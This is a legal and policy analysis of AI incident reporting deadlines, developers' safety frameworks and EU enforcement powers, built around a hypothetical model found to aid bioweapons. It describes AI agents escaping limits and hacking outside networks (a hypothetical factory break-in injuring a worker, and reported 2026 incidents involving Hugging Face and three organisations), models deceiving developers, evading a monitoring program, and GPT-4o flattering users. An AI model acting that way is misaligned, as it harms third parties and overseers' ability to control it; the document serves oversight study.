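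The shorter limit was a concession to New York's legislators. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only when an incident had definitely happened. Route Fifty interprets California's law as requiring the same certainty. However, California's statute uses the word "discovering", and the state could argue that a developer has discovered an incident once the evidence is strong, even if some doubt remains.

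The legislators dropped a broader definition of "safety incident". The first version of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, covered several kinds of incident, including some in which a model acted autonomously, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An alarming event that hurt nobody could have qualified, because the test did not require injury. The university study probably still would not have, since a study is not an incident.

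Illinois also has a 72-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and developers report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* also describes a 24-hour limit for some incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law's definitions closely follow those of the other two states.

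A 72-hour limit lets officials warn other companies while an attack is still going on. But a developer may not know by then whether the cause is an attack or a fault in its own software, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to have procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time. The burden is lighter than the EU's because the California and New York forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

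The table lists seven events and the ordinary deadline for the first report of each. It assumes that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the statutory threshold.

| Event | EU, for a signatory | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone permanently disables a power station; nobody is hurt | 2 days | 15 days, if the damage exceeds $1 billion | 72 hours, if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
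| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | 5 days | None | None |
| A user kills one person with a model's help | 10 days | None | None |
| A developer loses control of a model, which seriously injures one person | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | None, unless a listed harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours |
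| Police stop a biological attack before anyone is hurt | None | None | None |
| A study finds that a model can help make a biological weapon | None | None | None |

### A breach discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose an AI agent running on the January model breaks out of the limits its developer set and hacks into the network of a furniture factory in Poland. The model's developer has signed the Code. It learns at 10 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that its model was involved.

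If the agent only copied some files, the EU treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the first report is due by Saturday, 6 March. The company would be unwise to assume that the deadline moves to Monday. The three states require no report, because nobody was hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer. Nor would they require reports of other break-ins by AI agents, including those of 2026, unless the break-ins met one of the four state tests.

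Now suppose that the agent also interfered with a cutting machine, which injured a worker. Assume that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, that the company offers it in all three states, and that the company accepts at once that it lost control of the model. The deadlines are then:

- **2 March, 10 a.m.:** the company must tell the police or another suitable authority, if the agent still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
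- **4 March, 10 a.m.:** reports to New York and Illinois are due.
- **6 March:** the first EU report is due. The injury alone would have allowed until 16 March, but the limit for the breach is shorter.
- **16 March:** the report to California is due.
- **3 April:** the next EU report is due, if the company sent the first on 6 March and has not resolved the incident.
- **19 June:** the final EU report is due, if the company resolves the incident on 20 April.

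The factory's location in Poland doesn't matter under California's SB 53 or the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, because neither requires the incident to happen in the state.

If the company has strong evidence on 1 March but isn't certain until 10 March, New York's deadline is still 4 March, because reasonable belief is enough. The EU's is still 6 March on the better reading of the Code. In California, a company that took "discovering" to mean being certain would wait until 25 March, more than three weeks after it first had good reason to think its model had injured someone.

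### How a report leads back to the assessment

Signatories must investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident to improve their assessment of systemic risk. Most of the improvement comes from the root cause analysis. For example, the company might have stated in its Model Report that the risk of the agent escaping was acceptable because a monitoring program would shut the agent down. If the analysis finds that the program ran as designed but missed the break-in, the company can no longer rely on the program and must reassess the risk and update the Model Report.

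The company has to keep reporting every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", meaning that it has assessed the related risks and acted on them. This puts some pressure on the company and lets the AI Office follow the work as it happens. In the earlier example of the university study, no incident had occurred, so the office waited 81 days for the company's account.

Companies often depend on others to tell them about an incident. The factory's software supplier, for example, might notice the break-in first. The Code therefore requires signatories to help downstream companies, users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about any direct channels for reporting to the provider or the authorities.

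Under the California and New York laws, officials must review each developer's report, but the developer doesn't have to test the model again unless it has promised to in its own framework. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and officials may choose whether to review those reports. The university group could submit its study, but it would have to explain why a test result qualifies as an incident.

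A future federal rule could replace the state reports. California and New York can each designate federal reporting standards that are at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report when the report is filed. California's law has no such requirement, so the state might not receive reports even from a developer that complied fully.

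### Who can see the reports

The public will not normally see an incident report. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information in reports to the AI Office, and the Code does not require providers to publish those reports.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may pass them to other parts of the state government or to the federal government, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share reports with any other government body, must consider sending them to the attorney general, and can decide whether to weigh those risks. The New York State Senate describes wider access to incident reports as one way the state's law improves on California's. In Illinois, the attorney general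 receives the report directly.

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to describe a weakness that attackers could use. It also means a hospital using the same model as the furniture factory may never learn about the break-in unless the provider or an official warns it.

The public will instead get yearly summaries, which combine reports and leave out names. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official list of these summaries, showed none in August 2026. California's summary will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so a total of zero could mean either that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong fell outside the four categories. New York's first summary is due a year after California's and must include any changes to the law that its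 office recommends.

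## What have developers promised about models they have already released?

California can enforce the promises in a large developer's safety framework, but the best-known frameworks may not be the ones it can enforce. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) voluntary and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

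A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is harder to enforce. If Anthropic published a promised report a month late, it would break its own policy. But to enforce the promise, the attorney general would have to find it in Anthropic's legal framework as well, or show that the company had misled the public.

### Revising the rules and retesting the models

Revising a safety framework does not by itself commit a developer to retest the models it already sells. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list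 of changes, so outsiders have a good record of how the rules have changed.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company's reason, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, is that its models are approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates back to 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

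OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its *Preparedness Framework* by late November. When it described Astra's safeguards in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still applied the April 2025 version, so that is the version to judge the company against for now.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has probably made the most definite promise to reassess released models on a schedule. It has committed to publishing a *Risk Report* every three to six months that assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and explains why it continues to develop and offer them. It introduced these reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026.

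Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a *coverage date* that Anthropic chooses, no more than 30 days before publication. This includes models that Anthropic has not changed for a year, because reports are not tied to new releases. A report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it has decided that they could pose much greater risks than models in an earlier report. Those risks have to concern automated AI research or *high-stakes misalignment*, in which a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage those systems.

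For each model, Anthropic promises to describe the safeguards in place and the evidence about the model's capabilities and behaviour, including test results. It also promises to analyse the risk that remains after those safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This differs from the EU Code's test of whether the risks are acceptable, because Anthropic could in principle call a risk serious and still argue that the benefits outweigh it.

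Anthropic commits to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example, but it does not clearly promise to run new tests for each report. It may analyse similar models together, and it could present last year's results again if it thought they still held. A company with this policy could not simply leave the January model out of its next report after the university study. Whether it repeated the biological tests or only discussed the study would depend on how it interpreted "significant effort".

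The policy explicitly requires Anthropic to reconsider old decisions in light of new information only for internal use. If Anthropic begins using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable given what the company has since learned. The policy could easily have required the same for public releases. Its general duty to assess every available model partly overlaps with such a requirement, but a company can reassess a model without admitting that its earlier assessment was wrong.

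### Who writes, approves and reads the reports

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it implies for the company's plans. The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards, but must approve it only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

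The public gets a redacted version. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text. They could notice if the public version omitted a damaging result, and the policy lets them report a breach anonymously.

Anthropic also aims to have outside experts review its reports, but it requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and contains redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically accelerated progress. The January model could be very dangerous in biology and still fall far below that threshold.

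The Trust can request an outside review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with the company if they leave out confidential information. An outside biologist could therefore publicly challenge Anthropic's response to the university study, but the Trust would probably have to request the review first.

### What happens between reports

Anthropic promises an extra analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also promises one if it finds that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those of any model it has analysed publicly, and in that case it has 30 days to publish.

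New evidence about an unchanged public model fits neither category. The university study would not make the January model a new release, and the rule on internal models does not cover help with biological weapons. Under the policy, the company could wait for the next regular report.

The wait could be longer than six months because of the coverage date. Suppose the company adopted Anthropic's policy and published a Risk Report on 14 September 2026, with a coverage date of 15 August. The university study appeared on 7 September, after the coverage date, so the company could mention it in that report but would not have to. The next report would be due by 14 March 2027, 188 days after the study. In the worst case, evidence that arrives the day after the coverage date could go without a published response for about seven months.

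Anthropic leaves this gap because it wants to make these reports more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model, and last-minute updates make that harder. This is sensible for routine changes, but for an important study of weapons, the company could publish a short note at once and leave the full analysis for the next report.

Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, which would require it to respond faster if the model were already subject to the EU duties. In the earlier EU example, the AI Office received the company's account after 81 days. A Risk Report would come later, but it would be public.

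### What Anthropic would do about a bad result

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3" protections if it repeats the tests and finds that one of its released models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and higher numbers refer to stricter sets of safeguards. The ASL-3 protections include filters on dangerous requests and answers, restricted exemptions for trusted users, and continuous efforts to find ways round the filters.

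Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for adding these protections to a model that turns out to need them, and it does not commit the company to withdrawing the model in the meantime. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, but this leaves the decision to its executives.

Safeguards that Anthropic has already described in a Risk Report are slightly better protected. The company must either keep to the description or record and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It "should" also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could therefore weaken a filter in October and report the change in March without breaking the first commitment. A large increase in risk, however, would be hard to reconcile with the second.

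Firmer commitments to delay apply in two scenarios, both involving highly capable models as defined above:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it comes to believe that its lead is no longer significant.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

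New evidence about a released model would not trigger either promise, even if it showed convincingly that the model helps with biological weapons.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The previous version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required much more after a bad result. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. If Anthropic found that a model needed stronger protections than it had, the company had to reduce the risk promptly with temporary measures. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

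Version 2.2 also had a different rule on when to retest. Anthropic was to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic would therefore have had to consider better prompting and tools even if no outsider had published a study. But the rule was meant for the most capable models Anthropic could build, so an older model could go without reassessment once a stronger one replaced it. The present rule covers every public model, but under it Anthropic promises less about what will follow.

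Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company now distinguishes what it expects to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.1 of the policy, it added that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it to.

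The employee who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and he held the company responsible for this. He also argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, broadly accepts the case for change. It judges that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice, but that the new policy's effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

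Critics answer that a company should not make a promise, benefit from the trust it creates, and then withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks the new policy's exact wording matters less than usual because flexibility is its basic design principle. On this view, the text rules out so little that readers now have to judge whether they trust Anthropic's leaders.

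Anthropic's argument is stronger for new models than for released ones. A company that stops training new models may fall behind for good, but if it only blocks dangerous biology questions on one existing model, it loses some customers for a while and can continue its research. Withdrawing a leading model would hurt the company more, and would reduce the danger only slightly if competitors offered the same help to anyone who asked. But Anthropic could have kept a promise to restrict a dangerous capability while dropping the promise to stop development.

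### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new and updated deployments. These include new frontier models. They also include significant changes in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if OpenAI's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. If the company in the example had this framework, adding a web browser to the January model could require a new assessment. The university study would not clearly require one, because it changes neither the model nor the conditions of use.

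The study could require an update under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only for models covered by the AI Act. The framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the Act, therefore contains the company's clearest commitment on new evidence.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI publishes its findings with major deployments, so the framework provides a natural occasion to inform the public when a model comes out, but not when someone later discovers a problem with it.

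Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that changes made in April 2025 allow the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework therefore gives a specific reason for lowering standards after release, but it has no equally specific rule for raising them after a study like the university's.

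*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new text clearly better than the old one but underspecified, because the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked. Without such a standard, new evidence can weaken confidence in a safeguard without showing that OpenAI has broken its commitment.

OpenAI has since described stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The post divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. A model on public sale has already reached the last stage, so this review cannot trigger a reassessment of it. But OpenAI now also monitors its frontier models in most external settings, which could provide evidence that a model needs reassessing.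 According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions about whether protections are sufficient, so that step remains optional.

OpenAI's staffing for this work is also disputed, which matters because a promise to reassess models is worth little if nobody has time to do it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

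### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model's risks are low enough for release. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the company says it may update the safety case and its safeguards if monitoring after release shows this is necessary. An internal governance body reviews any material change to the safety case.

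This gives Google DeepMind a procedure for using new evidence, but the word "may" lets it decide that an update is unnecessary, and the clause sets no deadline. Under this clause, the example company's safety team could read the university study, conclude that the old argument still held, and never send the question to the governance body. Google has signed the Code, so it has less discretion over models covered by the EU duties.

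xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks, notes that xAI and the AI company Magic emphasise quantitative benchmarks much more than most others do. One of xAI's criteria was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests. If a tester ran the same requests on a released model and it answered one in ten, the company could hardly dispute that the model had failed. But a numerical rule can miss evidence of a different kind. A model could refuse 97% of the listed requests and still give expert help when a user asked in a way that the list did not include.

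In the same framework, xAI said it would temporarily shut a system down if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. This is more definite than anything in Anthropic's present policy about withdrawing a released model. But it would help only in extreme cases, and xAI would decide what counted as unjustifiable.

Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta anticipates the risks of each new frontier model by evaluating a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies'. If the university group found a dangerous ability in a competitor's model, Meta could use that finding to plan its own tests. The procedure is for models in development, so it does not oblige Meta to reassess models it has already released. Meta's own promises matter more because it has not signed the Code.

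### A fuller clause

METR's sample framework, last revised in November 2025, shows what a more complete promise could look like. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, and does not present it as ideal or even sufficient. Developers can copy the text freely.

Under the sample, the company runs lighter tests at set points during development, such as at each doubling of effective compute and before giving the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment before release, and again whenever there is a material change in the model, its surroundings, or the decision to accept the risk "or its underlying assumptions". That last phrase would cover the university study, which undermines the company's assumption that its tests were strong enough.

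A further clause adopts the Code's test for updating a Model Report, and expressly names better ways of drawing out a model's abilities as a possible reason for an update. A model can therefore need a new assessment even if it hasn't changed. Anthropic's rule on extra analyses and OpenAI's list of covered deployments leave out this case.

SB 53 requires developers to explain when a model counts as "substantially modified", and METR suggests in a footnote that this clause could also serve as that explanation. If a developer put the clause in its Californian framework, the state could enforce it. A developer that wanted to avoid this could limit the promise to models under the AI Act, as OpenAI has done.

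The sample still has weaknesses. It requires a "timely" update without defining the word, and it lets each company choose the committee that will oversee risk. A developer could improve it by adding deadlines, for instance 30 days to decide whether an outside study is credible and 60 more to repeat the relevant tests. The developer could also promise to publish any decision to reject a study, so that the researchers could reply.

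The table compares the main clauses. "Discretion" means that the company has described a possible response without promising it.

| Framework | New evidence about an unchanged model | Regular interval for released models | If safeguards prove inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Covered in the next Risk Report; no earlier trigger | Three to six months | Discretion, apart from promises to delay highly capable models in two scenarios |
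| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not on the list of covered deployments | None fixed | Discretion; leadership decides |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, for EU models | Updated report if the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Six months, unless capabilities have not materially changed | Limits on availability or new safeguards, as the Code requires |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Discretion, after monitoring | None fixed | Discretion |
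| METR's sample | New assessment and updated report | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New safeguards, then another assessment |

### Do companies keep these promises?

Most public comparisons of frameworks examine what companies have written. METR, for example, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies it examined and measures to protect model weights in 11. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares company policies with the Code's requirements. It covers eight companies but lists no frameworks for three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Readers can use such comparisons to find missing or vague promises, but not to check whether a company that promised to repeat its tests did so.

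In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several failures, which it still lists on its website. It had finished its latest evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

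The three-day delay is trivial in itself. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test done on time can still be too weak, and the company in the example made the same kind of mistake. Anthropic judged that all these failures posed minimal risk. That judgment is less reliable than the admissions, because Anthropic was assessing its own work and had little to gain from inventing faults.

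Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent evaluations when they should have been improving their methods. That may well be right, since a careful test twice a year can be more informative than a rushed one every quarter. The change also shows that a company can respond to breaking a voluntary rule by relaxing it.

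Outsiders will be somewhat more likely to detect such failures in future. Anthropic's current policy commits it to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures. The reviewer would notice a Risk Report that came out two months late or left out a public model. But the review does not cover whether the company's conclusions were correct, and Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

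### Two unscheduled reassessments

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company can revise its judgement quickly. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, 26 days after reaching that conclusion, it had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and decided that Astra did meet the threshold.

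However, Astra was not yet on the market, so OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards without taking anything away from customers. The evidence also came from OpenAI's own staff, and a company may be slower to accept an outsider's finding about a product that is already earning it money.

An earlier case did involve a model in public use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later acknowledged that its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also acknowledged that none of those tests had checked specifically for excessive flattery.

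Millions of people could see the fault in that episode, and OpenAI could fix it by returning to the previous version. But in the case of the university study, ordinary users would not notice that the January model could help make a biological weapon, and the company would have no safe earlier version of it to restore, because the model had that ability from the day of its release.

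## Who can enforce these duties, and what have they done so far?

In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it acts through the AI Office. American states rely on their attorneys general to enforce their laws, and the attorneys general can ask a court to impose penalties.

### Alerts and requests for information

A case can start with the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to wait for someone to be harmed, so the university study of the January model could support an alert. The university researchers could send their paper to panel members.

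After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's own explanation, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but a recital cannot make those follow-ups mandatory. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alert, though it records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

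The Commission can also act without an alert. It can request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

In the example, the AI Office could ask which prompts and tools the company's testers used in January, on what date its safety team read the study, and what the team did next. It probably could not demand the results of tests the company never ran, because the article covers information and not new work. But a company that had ignored the study would have to admit this in writing or risk a fine for misleading the Commission.

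### The Commission's own tests

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert, and the text does not then require it to request information first. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

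Under procedural rules adopted in July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which should stop the provider from learning the test questions. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with that provider or others over at least the previous 12 months.

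The AI Office could therefore repeat the biological tests on a version of the January model without safeguards, using strong prompts and a full set of tools. The company would not have redone its assessment, but it would find the old one hard to defend if the Commission's experts confirmed the university's result.

### Orders, interim measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider, and a provider that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists them:

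- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. (Article 54 is about the representatives that companies from outside the EU must appoint.) Read literally, the text lets the Commission order a provider to complete its paperwork, but the Commission cannot use the same power to order a new risk assessment. This may be a drafting oversight. A recital that SpringLex (2024) reproduces says more generally that compliance should be enforceable through requests for measures, but it mentions safeguards and limits on availability, not reassessment.

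The Commission still has indirect ways to get a reassessment. It could restrict the model's availability and say it will lift the restriction once the provider produces convincing new tests. It could also negotiate through formal talks, which it calls a *structured dialogue*. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, the provider might offer to retest the model every three months and add filters if the results are bad. Of all the routes, negotiation seems the most likely to produce a precise duty with set dates.

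In urgent cases, the July 2026 rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and have evidence that on its face shows an infringement. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and an implementing regulation is only supposed to fill in the details of the Act.

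The Commission can also fine providers, including for breaches of Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million.

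Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the July rules, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing infringement ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If the company ignored the university study until September 2028, the Commission could fine it until at least September 2033.

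Under the same rules, the Commission can reopen a case it has closed if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. Suppose the AI Office had looked into the January model in the spring and closed the case because the model gave no useful help with weapons in the company's tests. The study would show that those results were wrong, so the Commission could reopen the case even though the model had not changed.

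### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used its power to request information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all of the requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, is also closer to the events. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

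Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the second set in an interview summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor model use after release.

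The last two subjects matter most for reassessment. When the Commission asked companies how they look for new evidence, it had not yet had a public dispute with any provider about how to respond to such evidence. In November, Virkkunen said the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

It was also unclear whether the companies had to answer at all. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and can be fined only for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act has the same arrangement, but only for certain AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. For models, Article 91 says the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The better reading is therefore that the August requests were binding, despite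 their title. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* also reports that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament beforehand that such requests would become mandatory in August.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talks are not enough. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Talks are quick and may well get better information from a cooperative company, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has been asked about a particular study or what it answered.

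The AI Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office this size can question a few dozen companies, but it could not repeat every doubtful test on every model they sell.

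### Questions about the summer's incidents

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first difficult case. AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and models from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the end of July, officials had not decided whether to follow up formally.

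The AI Office later judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon a few days later. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she explained that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, so it asked how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

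She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, the Code's reporting deadlines are less useful than they appear, because they start only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Her account also suggests that some companies' monitoring is too weak to detect when a model needs reassessing.

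In its earlier questions, the Commission reportedly asked the two companies how they had changed their risk assessments after the incidents, which is the closest it is known to have come to asking for a reassessment. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step, which an investigation could follow, although some headlines already called this an investigation. The Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings, an evaluation of its own, an order or a fine under these powers by early December.

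Some observers want the Commission to move faster. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, researchers and civil-society groups urged it before enforcement began to use its new tools "with confidence". Virkkunen has sometimes sounded equally firm. According to cash.ch, she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she allowed that such warnings might be partly marketing.

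### Does the Act cover a model under test?

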